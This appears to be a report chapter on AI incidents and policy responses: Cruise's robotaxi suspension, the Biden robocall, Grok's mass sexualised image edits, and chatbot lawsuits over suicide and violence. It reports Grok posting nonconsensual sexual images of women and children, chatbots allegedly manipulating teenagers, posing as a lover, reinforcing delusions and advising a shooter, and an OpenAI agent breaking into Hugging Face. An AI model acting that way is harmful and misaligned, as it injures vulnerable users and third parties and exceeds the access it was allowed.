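The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, effective immediately. That morning Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, had phoned the department's director in what he later called a "Hail Mary". Cruise could request a hearing within five days, but the suspension would stay in force in the meantime. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date. Cruise had to convince the department that it had fixed the problems, and until then it could test its cars in California only with a safety driver.

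Withdrawing a permit therefore constrains a company much faster than fining it does. A regulator usually has to build a case before it can impose a fine, and the company keeps operating in the meantime. A company that loses its permit has to make the case for getting it back, and it loses revenue until it does. NHTSA's penalty came almost a year after the accident, and the criminal fine came more than 13 months after it.

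| Date | Consequence | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | California suspends Cruise's driverless permits | Both the dragging and the disclosure |
| 27 October 2023 | Cruise tells NHTSA that it is pausing driverless service in all its markets | Both |
| 2 November 2023 | Cruise files a recall of 950 driving systems to correct their response to collisions | The dragging |
| November 2023 | Vogt resigns | Both |
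| 14 December 2023 | Cruise announces that it will lay off 24% of its staff | Both, through the lost business |
| January 2024 | Cruise offers California's Public Utilities Commission $75,000 to settle a complaint about withheld information | The disclosure |
| September 2024 | Cruise agrees to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty | The disclosure |
| November 2024 | Cruise agrees to pay a $500,000 criminal fine | The disclosure |
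| December 2024 | GM stops funding robotaxis | Disputed |

Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise had almost 4,000 employees before the layoffs and that GM replaced nearly all of Cruise's management. Eleven of the people who left had been directly or indirectly involved in briefing regulators. Cruise also settled with the injured woman, reportedly for between $8 million and $12 million, a cost of the accident itself.

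The two federal penalties for poor disclosure came to $2 million. According to S&P Global, GM's finance chief said the company spent about $2 billion a year on Cruise, so the penalties equalled less than nine hours of that spending. Losing its permits did Cruise far more damage, but the loss is harder to attribute to one cause. The DMV gave two separate grounds, either of which could have justified a suspension: the car's behaviour showed that Cruise's vehicles weren't safe, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

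The timing suggests that the second ground mattered a lot. On 16 October, three days after the DMV received the full video, one of its officials was still hinting to Cruise that the department wanted to close the matter before turning to the company's plan to expand its fleet. A week later, a political consultant told Cruise that the DMV was angry because it did not believe it had seen the whole video in the first meeting. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". But this evidence comes from the recollections and messages of Cruise's own people, and the DMV may simply have needed eleven days to study the video. If Cruise had been frank on 3 October, it would still have needed a recall, and perhaps a pause while it fixed the software, but it would probably have kept more of the goodwill it needed to resume service quickly.

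### Waymo kept going

The suspension applied only to Cruise. Its main rival, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, kept its permits. San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, tried to widen the response. On the day of the suspension, he repeated the city's call for the Public Utilities Commission to reverse its approval of unlimited robotaxi expansion (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023). This was a typical attempt to use a policy window, with a proposal that predated the accident. The attempt failed in the long run, as the commission approved Waymo's expansion across 18 Californian counties in August 2026 (Hubbard, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026).

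Reporting rules changed little for other companies. The federal order that Cruise broke dated from 2021, so the accident led NHTSA to enforce a rule it already had. In 2025 the agency relaxed that order, giving companies five days instead of one to report a serious crash. NHTSA's settlement imposed stricter duties on Cruise alone. For at least two years, Cruise had to report its mileage, fleet size, software updates and traffic violations, and meet the regulator every quarter. GM gave up on robotaxis less than three months after the settlement, so most of these duties soon had no operations to cover.

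Waymo, meanwhile, grew quickly. By August 2024 it provided more than 100,000 paid rides a week, twice as many as a few months earlier (Mathews, 2024, *Alphabet's robo-taxi service hits a major new milestone after doubling ridership*). Weekly rides passed 250,000 in April 2025 and reached 500,000 in early 2026 (InsideEVs, *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*). By October 2026 Waymo had about 4,000 cars and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Dimauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*).

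Waymo's growth after the accident fits the prediction that rivals hardly slow down when the consequences fall only on the company at fault. The support is weak, though, because Waymo may have had little to correct. Its cars had not dragged anybody, and it had not lost the DMV's trust. Cruise's absence left Waymo with one less competitor in San Francisco, but much of Waymo's growth came from entering other cities, so it is unclear how many of its additional rides resulted from the accident.

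Waymo did limit its service in a smaller way in 2026, when it stopped driving on freeways for more than two months. Hubbard calculates that its rides in California were about 9% below June's level in July and August, then reached a record in September, after freeway service had resumed. In the third quarter, Waymo reported 6.0 collisions per million miles, counting any contact, however minor. This was its lowest rate in the seven quarters with comparable data.

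### Uber's crash in Tempe

Uber's accident was worse than Cruise's, but the company faced milder legal consequences. On 18 March 2018, one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. Federal investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The emergency brake was off, so the safety driver was responsible for stopping the car, but she had been looking at her phone.

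Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days later, faster than California acted against Cruise. Uber closed its Arizona operation that May and resumed testing on public roads in Pittsburgh in December, on a smaller scale. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging the company. They charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Cruise's accident caused an injury, not a death as Uber's had, but Cruise still faced a criminal charge because of what it had left out of a report.

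Uber's crash also did not drive away investors. In April 2019, Toyota, its supplier Denso and the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to put $1 billion into Uber's self-driving unit, valuing the unit at $7.25 billion. Uber sold the unit to a smaller developer, Aurora, in December 2020 and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. By then, almost three years had passed since the crash, and the pandemic had sharply reduced Uber's main business. The crash delayed the unit's work and damaged its reputation, but a shortage of money better explains the sale.

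### Would GM have left anyway?

GM's announcement of 10 December 2024 cited an "increasingly competitive robotaxi market" and the time and resources needed to expand the business, but did not mention the accident (GM, 2024). GM expected to save more than $1 billion a year and planned to use Cruise's engineers to develop driver assistance for private cars.

Cruise's accounts support the view that GM would have left in any case. GM had already invested $10 billion, according to S&P Global. Quartz's *General Motors Company (GM) reports earnings* puts Cruise's 2023 loss at $2.7 billion, and the accident happened only in October of that year. GM had once planned for Cruise to bring in $1 billion in revenue in 2025, but Cruise was far from that goal. Ford and Volkswagen had also closed their jointly owned self-driving company, Argo AI, in October 2022, without an accident forcing them to.

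Cruise was trying to grow when the accident happened, seeking permission for a larger fleet in San Francisco and preparing to enter other cities. GM cut its spending on Cruise after the accident, according to ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis*, and Cruise's loss fell to $1.7 billion in 2024. The competition GM cited as a reason for its retreat was also partly a result of the accident, since Cruise had still not restarted its driverless service while Waymo was doubling its rides. GM would have had to pay for a second launch against a rival with a growing lead.

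The accident therefore probably brought GM's exit forward and made it more likely, but large losses had already left Cruise dependent on GM's willingness to keep funding it. Cruise might have survived the suspension with a richer or more patient owner. If GM would have quit within a few years anyway, the accident took away those years and any chance Cruise had of becoming profitable in them. The $10 billion GM had already spent went toward trying to build robotaxis, and GM would have spent it even without the accident.

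## Faked voices and sexual images of real people, 2024 to 2026

In late January 2024, a faked phone message in President Joe Biden's voice and faked sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread within days of each other. The phone message led to a federal ruling in less than three weeks. Congress took 16 months to pass a law against images like those of Swift. The European Union banned apps that make such images only after a much larger wave of them at the start of 2026.

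Both cases were malicious use, unlike the Cruise accident. The perpetrators used companies' products, so governments had to decide whether to act against the user, the company that carried the fake or the company that made the tool.

### The Biden robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's primary election, a phone service placed 9,581 automated calls to likely Democratic voters. A voice resembling Biden's told them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had ordered the calls. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer wrote the script, an acquaintance produced the voice for $150 with software from ElevenLabs, and the calls displayed the phone number of a Democratic organiser who had nothing to do with them. Kramer later said he had wanted to highlight the need for AI rules.

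The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates phone companies and broadcasters. On 31 January its chair, Jessica Rosenworcel, proposed to count AI-generated voices as "artificial" under a 1991 law on unwanted calls. The commissioners agreed unanimously on 2 February and released the ruling on 8 February, 18 days after the calls.

The FCC could move so fast because it only had to interpret an existing law. It had also started early, opening an inquiry into AI calls in November 2023 that drew comments from 26 state attorneys general, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation* (2024). *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), by the law firm Wiley, pointed out that AI-voice calls remained legal under the same restrictions as other recorded calls, although many headlines announced a ban. Those restrictions generally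 require the recipient's consent. Kramer's calls were probably illegal even without the ruling, because his message was a recording and the 1991 law already covered recordings. The ruling made more difference for AI voices that talk with people live.

In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million under a different law, from 2009, which forbids displaying a false phone number to defraud or cause harm. That law applies whatever the caller says and whoever's voice he uses. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). A federal judge in a civil case then ordered him to pay $7,500 to each voter who had sued and barred him from doing the same thing anywhere in the country. By December 2025 Kramer was refusing to pay either the fine or the voters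 (Insurance Journal, 2025).

Lingo Telecom, a phone company that had carried many of the calls, settled for $1 million, half of what the FCC had first proposed. It also had to verify the identity and line of business of every customer, and to vouch for a caller's number only if it had issued that number itself, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). These duties probably did more to prevent a repeat than the $6 million fine against Kramer. A consultant who won't pay a fine that large has little reason to fear a larger one, but Lingo carries calls for many customers and has a business to protect.

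### Why AI-made campaign ads spread anyway

Two and a half years later, campaigns were routinely paying for AI-made fakes of politicians. In the 2026 Texas Senate race, Ken Paxton's campaign ran an ad in which his opponent, James Talarico, appears to rewrite the Book of Genesis so that God is "nonbinary". Dale Leal explains in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026) that the ad draws on remarks Talarico made but invents the scene, and that a notice about AI appears only after 20 seconds.

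The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found about $20 million of spending on AI-made ads by late May 2026. Its total was just under $80 million in early September. By mid-October it was $137 million (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). A count cited after the election was $187 million, more than 3,000 times the figure for 2024, and 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*).

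The multiple is so large partly because it implies that campaigns spent only about $60,000 on such ads in 2024. The $187 million is also less than 2% of the more than $10 billion that campaigns and outside groups spent on advertising. But these counts miss a lot. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that the researchers look for news reports, AI disclaimers and visual signs of AI. They can therefore miss a convincing fake that has no label, and in September, 69% of the ads they had found carried no disclaimer. In the other direction, they count the whole cost of an ad even if AI made only part of it.

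In 2023, before the robocall, the campaign group Public Citizen petitioned the Federal Election Commission (FEC) to regulate these ads. The FEC's first vote deadlocked along party lines, with the Republican Allen Dickerson arguing that Congress had given it no power over deepfakes, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Generated Deepfake Campaign Ads Escape Regulators’ Scrutiny*. Public Citizen filed again in July 2023, and 52 members of Congress wrote in support. In September 2024, eight months after the robocall, the commissioners voted not to write a rule. They stated instead that the existing ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" also covers AI, according to the FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024). That ban is aimed at people who pretend to speak for another candidate or party, so it probably doesn't cover an ad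 like Paxton's, which openly attacks an opponent.

The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* (2024) describes the disagreement among the FEC's commissioners. The Republican chairman, Sean Cooksey, thought the technology was too new and the agency too inexperienced for a general rule. He preferred to judge each case individually. The Democratic vice chair, Ellen Weintraub, replied that the FEC could at least have settled what counts as misrepresentation and what a disclaimer achieves before the 2024 election.

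In July 2024 the FCC proposed requiring broadcasters to announce when a political ad contains AI-generated content. It never adopted the proposal, although alarm about deepfakes was no weaker than in February. This time the FCC needed a new rule, its Republican members objected, and the target was campaigns' own advertising. No one defended Kramer's calls, but almost any candidate might want to use an AI-made ad, including those who go on to write the laws.

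### The Taylor Swift images and the Take It Down Act

The sexual images of Swift appeared on the social network X in the same week as the New Hampshire calls. One post drew more than 45 million views before X suspended the account, and for a few days X blocked searches for her name. *Statement of Chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel* (2024) mentioned both a "vile video featuring Taylor Swift" and the fake candidate calls as reasons for the FCC's ruling. But the FCC could act only on the calls, and no federal agency had a comparable old law for images on a website.

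Within a week, senators introduced a bill that would let victims sue the people who make or share such fakes. The Senate passed it in July 2024, but the House of Representatives didn't take it up. Another bill, the Take It Down Act, became law on 19 May 2025 after the House approved it 409 to 2. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-made ones, punishable by up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request.

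The Swift images may not have contributed much. Members of Congress had proposed laws on sexual deepfakes in 2023, before the images existed. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024, and Cruz campaigned for it mainly with the story of Elliston Berry, a Texas schoolgirl. A classmate had made fake nude pictures of her in October 2023, and Snapchat took months to remove them. Like other focusing events, the Swift images made millions of people aware of the problem at once, but the bill's supporters thought a star with lawyers was a less persuasive example than a teenager whom no platform would help.

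The law also gave platforms a year, until 19 May 2026, to set up their removal procedures. The largest known wave of such images came before that deadline.

### Grok's image editor

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, the Elon Musk company that also owned X. In the last days of December 2025, X users began asking Grok to alter photos of women and children, often to put them in bikinis or remove their clothes, and Grok posted the results publicly. Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Grok had posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that, and it posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, The New York Times, 2026).

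Several groups estimated how many of these images were sexual. The Times journalists ran 525,000 images through two AI models, one to find women and one to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images and extrapolated to the full set, which Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts at 4.6 million. The researcher Genevieve Oh analysed a single day of Grok's posts, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Bouchaud examined 20,000 images for the group AI Forensics in *Grok Unleashed* and gave no overall total.

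| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Result | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 1.8 million (41% of all images) | About 8,300 |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | About 3 million (65%) | About 11,400 |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | About 160,000 | About 6,700 |
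| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% of the sample | No estimate |

The hourly figures are close, given that the studies used different definitions and different days. CCDH's figure is the highest, partly because it includes men and children and counts anyone in underwear or swimwear. Its estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is based on 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age add further uncertainty.

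Researchers who count what images show can't tell whether the people in them had agreed. The best evidence on consent is a small study by a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin, who read about 500 posts addressed to Grok. Nearly three-quarters of the posts asked for nonconsensual images of real women or minors, according to The Guardian.

xAI changed the product twice in January. On 8 January it limited image generation on X to paying users, which cut the volume sharply but also meant that it was now charging for the feature. The British prime minister's office called this insulting to victims. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia a day later, and the Philippines followed within the week. On 14 January X announced that nobody could use Grok's account there to put real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely refused bikinis but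 still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that the limits did not cover Grok's separate app and website. A day after the second change, 29% of the child images in CCDH's sample were still online. The three countries lifted their blocks within about three weeks, after receiving assurances from the company.

Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had opened investigations by then. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, began a formal investigation on 12 January, California's attorney general followed on 14 January, and the European Commission opened proceedings against X on 26 January under its law on large online platforms. A coalition of 28 advocacy groups asked Apple and Google to drop X and Grok from their app stores, according to a report carried by Newswav.

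The timing suggests that outside pressure mattered, since the stricter limit came after the first two blocks and two days after Ofcom's announcement. Before that, xAI had reasons to leave the feature alone. On 6 January, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, reported the highest engagement in the site's history. The same day, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion from investors, most of whom had presumably committed their money before the scandal. This was a clear case of a hazard externality, because the company got the attention while the women in the pictures suffered the harm.

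Governments had more options with Grok than with earlier, widely copied deepfake software, because Grok ran on one company's servers and the company could change it overnight.

### From removing images to banning the tools

The Take It Down Act applies to images once someone has published them. Many of Grok's images were probably outside its scope because they showed women in bikinis, and the law covers only nudity and sexual acts. After January 2026, lawmakers turned their attention to the tools that generate such images.

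Minnesota banned AI products that "nudify" people on 7 May 2026, with 197 legislators in favour and one against. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. A federal judge refused to suspend the law on 31 July and again on 4 September (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026).

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act meant chiefly to simplify the Act and delay its high-risk rules. The proposal did not ban nudification apps, but after the Grok images, the European Parliament and the member states' governments added a ban during their negotiations. The amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The ban, which also covers AI-generated images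 of child sexual abuse, has applied since 2 December.

Lawmakers in both places had raised the idea before the scandal. Minnesota state senator Erin Maye Quade proposed a similar bill early in 2025, but it stalled. In November 2025 the European Parliament called for urgent action on AI "nudity apps". On 18 December, less than two weeks before Musk's bikini picture, Britain's government announced a plan to ban such apps. Britain's Parliament had also passed a law in 2025 against creating intimate images without consent, but ministers did not bring it into force until February 2026.

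Grok's images therefore seem to have sped up these measures but not inspired them. The evidence is strongest for the EU, where the Commission's draft, written six weeks before the scandal, left the ban out. The bill delaying the high-risk rules had to become law before August 2026, when those rules would otherwise have applied, so negotiators could add the ban to a bill that had to pass quickly. Without such a bill, the ban might have taken years, since the AI Act took more than three years from proposal to law. This is close to Kingdon's policy window, except that much of the urgency came from a deadline set long before the scandal.

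### Free expression and enforcement

American courts have been much harder on laws against election deepfakes than on laws against sexual ones. California passed two election laws in 2024, after Musk shared a parody of Kamala Harris that used a cloned voice. The parody's maker, Christopher Kohls, sued, and in August 2025 a federal judge struck down both laws. One required platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates. The other covered "materially deceptive" election content and let anyone who received it sue, so someone could have faced trial over a joke (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Kohls v. Bonta*, 2025). Another judge struck down Hawaii's law in January 2026 because it restricted political speech based on its content and speaker (The Washington Times, 2026).

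Supporters of such laws argue that a voter who hears a fake two days before an election has no time to find out the truth. The Kramer case is a partial answer, because the government could punish Kramer for the false phone number, and voters could sue over an attempt to keep them from voting, without any court having to decide which political messages are deceptive. But this approach works only when the faker does something else illegal, and running a misleading ad on television isn't illegal.

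The free-speech objection to banning sexual images is weaker, since they contribute little to public debate and directly harm a particular person. In the Minnesota case, xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing them. But the judge's refusal to block the law was preliminary and rested partly on xAI having waited almost three months to sue. Minnesota's separate ban on election deepfakes survived a similar request in February 2026 because the legislator challenging it had waited 16 months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). Neither court has found the law before it constitutional.

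The Take It Down Act's 48-hour removal deadline raises the more serious free-speech worry. Digital rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that platforms would delete lawful posts instead of checking each complaint, and that people could use false complaints to silence critics. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which has campaigned for years for criminal penalties, shared this concern about the removal rule. Supporters reply that a person filing a request must sign it and state a good-faith belief that the image is nonconsensual, and that a slower process would be useless because copies spread within hours. Both points are reasonable, but the law has no penalty for false requests, and adding one would place little burden on genuine victims.

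Enforcement is the harder problem. A ban can't remove image models that people already run on their own computers, and scammers who clone voices already break fraud laws. *Sexualized images on X* reports that even on X, nudification reaches well beyond Grok, and that X blocked research into it by Marsh's organisation. The usual reply is that most users won't look for specialist software if the easy tools refuse, and the numbers support this. The forum Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest of its kind, hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos at its peak in 2023, while Grok posted more sexualised images than that in a typical day. The comparison is rough because videos take more work than pictures, but it suggests that rules binding a few large companies could prevent most of this material, even if they don't stop the most determined abusers.

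## Lawsuits over chatbots, suicide and violence

The harm that families blame on chatbots mostly happens in private, to one person at a time. The public often learns of a death only when the family sues months later, so public attention comes suddenly with the lawsuit. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, counted more than 30 suits against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harm to chatbot users or their victims, and another 30 filed on a single day in September 2026.

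### The first suits

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose users talk with invented characters. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its founders and Google, which had rehired the founders. She alleged that they designed the app to manipulate users like her son and that it passed itself off as a real person and even a lover.

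The defendants argued that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's words as free speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead, saying she was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech "at this stage", according to a news report republished by Middle Tennessee State University. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she also ruled that the app counts as a product where a claim concerns its design rather than the ideas it expresses. This matters because manufacturers are liable for defective designs, while American courts seldom hold a publisher liable for what a reader does. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman predicted that the decision would bring more suits, though early wins might give plaintiffs false hope.

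No jury tested Garcia's allegations, because the defendants settled her case and four others in January 2026, according to Duffy in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Conway ruled only that such a claim can go forward and did not decide whether the app caused the death.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI. Their main allegation, summarised in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* by their law firm, Edelson, is that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages during months of conversations and nobody meaningfully intervened. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. In a court filing that November, it argued that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI has admitted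 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, Gizmodo reported. A person in distress who talks to a chatbot for hours every day is more exposed to that weakness than someone who asks it a quick question.

### What the companies changed

Both companies changed their products repeatedly, usually within weeks of a suit or other bad news.

| Event | Change that followed |
|---|---|
| October 2024: Garcia sues Character.AI | The company announces crisis-line pop-ups and tighter filters for minors |
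| December 2024: two Texas families sue | Within days, Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers |
| 26 August 2025: the Raines sue OpenAI | OpenAI launches parental controls on 29 September |
| 16 September 2025: Garcia and other parents testify in the US Senate | OpenAI announces age prediction the same day and begins using it in January 2026 |
| September 2025: more families sue Character.AI, and federal regulators question it | On 29 October it announces an end to open-ended chat for under-18s |
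| February 2026: the Tumbler Ridge shooting | OpenAI promises Canada a direct police contact and better detection of banned users who return |
| June 2026: Florida sues OpenAI | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August |
| September and October 2026: British Columbia and eight US states sue OpenAI | On 30 October OpenAI announces new limits on information about weapons and past attacks |

Timing alone is weak evidence that a lawsuit caused a change, because there are so many suits that almost any change comes soon after one. On 28 April 2026, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) promised more news on detecting danger that builds up over a long conversation. Seven Tumbler Ridge families sued the next day, and OpenAI published the details on 14 May. That work had begun before the suit, although OpenAI may have expected to be sued. There is better evidence that outside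 pressure led to Character.AI's limits on minors, because the company cited questions from regulators and recent news reports as reasons for them.

In Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers used more than 4,000 prompts to compare ChatGPT before and after the August 2026 launch. ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual roleplay. But after the launch, it failed to refer users to crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases that called for it, and some protections had become worse. The testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked teen accounts, and no parent's account received an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of such conversations. Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even when the tester claimed to be 13. Tests by people posing as teenagers can't show how many real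 teenagers came to harm, and other updates to the model may explain part of the decline. Still, the results suggest that legal pressure can lead a company to release a new feature much sooner than it gets that feature to work.

### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then an educator and five children at her former school. She also killed herself. The Government of British Columbia (2026) reported 27 wounded.

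Eight months earlier, in June 2025, OpenAI's automated system had flagged her account over conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the conversations and some recommended calling the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI closed the account. She opened a second one, which the company says it discovered only after the police had released her name.

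OpenAI admits that it reviewed and banned the first account without telling the police, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April. The dispute is over who made that decision and why. Thirty people who were at the school, including students and teachers, allege that the public relations team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled the safety staff. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved, and denied that public relations had played any part. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) reports that the chatbot also gave the shooter advice. If so, the case concerns the product's design as well as the decision not to tell the police.

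In June 2025, OpenAI's rule was to call the police only about an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" (quoted in Geist (2026), *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*). Canadian ministers summoned the company to Ottawa two weeks after the shooting and threatened to regulate it. Two days after the meeting, OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, Ann O'Leary, wrote to them that the rule was now more flexible. She said a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be reported, and that OpenAI would report the same account if it discovered it today (O'Leary (2026)).

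O'Leary's letter, written 16 days after the shooting, also shows that the shooting did not cause this change, since OpenAI had loosened the rule "several months" before the letter. The lawsuits of late 2025 are a more likely cause, since by then OpenAI faced claims over a killing as well as over suicides. OpenAI evidently hadn't applied the new rule to the account it had already closed, because by its own reasoning it would then have called the police before the attack. In March, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to recheck every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman (2026)).

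OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). The company gave no earlier figure for comparison, so outsiders can't tell whether referrals have increased, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI has promised a fuller report in early 2027. ChatGPT will also be able to end conversations in which a user seems fixated on violence.

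Because attackers are rare, reporting more users to the police would also mean reporting more innocent people. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 1,000 of a billion users are planning an attack, and that a filter catches 90% of them but also flags one in 10,000 of the other users. It would flag 900 attackers and about 100,000 innocent people. Human reviewers can remove many of the false alarms, but they have to make the kind of judgement that OpenAI's staff disagreed about in June 2025. Liability pushes companies towards reporting, since a missed attacker led to 37 private suits, while a person whom the police question by mistake will seldom sue. Geist therefore argues for more openness about how companies handle threats rather than for more reports to the police.

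### Governments join the plaintiffs

In January 2025, three months after Garcia sued, a California state senator introduced a bill on companion chatbots, which are built for continuing, human-like relationships. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, so the law added to the pressure from lawsuits.

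In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they tested companion chatbots, made money from them and limited harm to children. The agency used its power to demand information for a study, and did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, alleging that the company had marketed ChatGPT as safe without warning users of its dangers. The state's attorney general is also conducting a criminal investigation over an April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The accused gunman allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice before the shooting. In response to a private suit over the same shooting, OpenAI said that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI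 Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 21 September over the Tumbler Ridge school shooting. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) reports that the province wants OpenAI to help pay for a replacement school and mental health care, and wants a court order changing how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence. CKOM, a Canadian radio station, put public spending on a new school and health centre for the town at $200 million. The province has previously brought similar lawsuits against tobacco and opioid companies to recover public costs.

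On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits under their consumer protection laws. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some people to harm themselves or others. Although the case is about children, the states also raised much broader fears about AI. Some want the courts to restrict self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that the models share human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). The headline of Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) suggests that the states also complained about hacking by AI agents. OpenAI's agent had broken into Hugging Face three months earlier.

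OpenAI replied that its protections for young people were "industry-leading", that no system was perfect, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. It also wants state policies to apply to "the entire AI industry". As in the race models, a rule hurts a company less if it also binds its rivals. After Meta agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over children's safety on social media, it quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026).

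The Meta settlement shows how expensive such suits can become, but the coalition against OpenAI is much smaller so far. Forty-two attorneys general joined the litigation against Meta in 2023, while eight sued OpenAI in October, seven of them Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

### How often users are in crisis, and what caused it

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, have a conversation in a given week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT now has more than a billion weekly users, so the same rate would give at least 1.5 million. The estimate depends on OpenAI's own detection methods. It counts people who were in crisis while using ChatGPT, including some whom it may have made safer, so it doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed.

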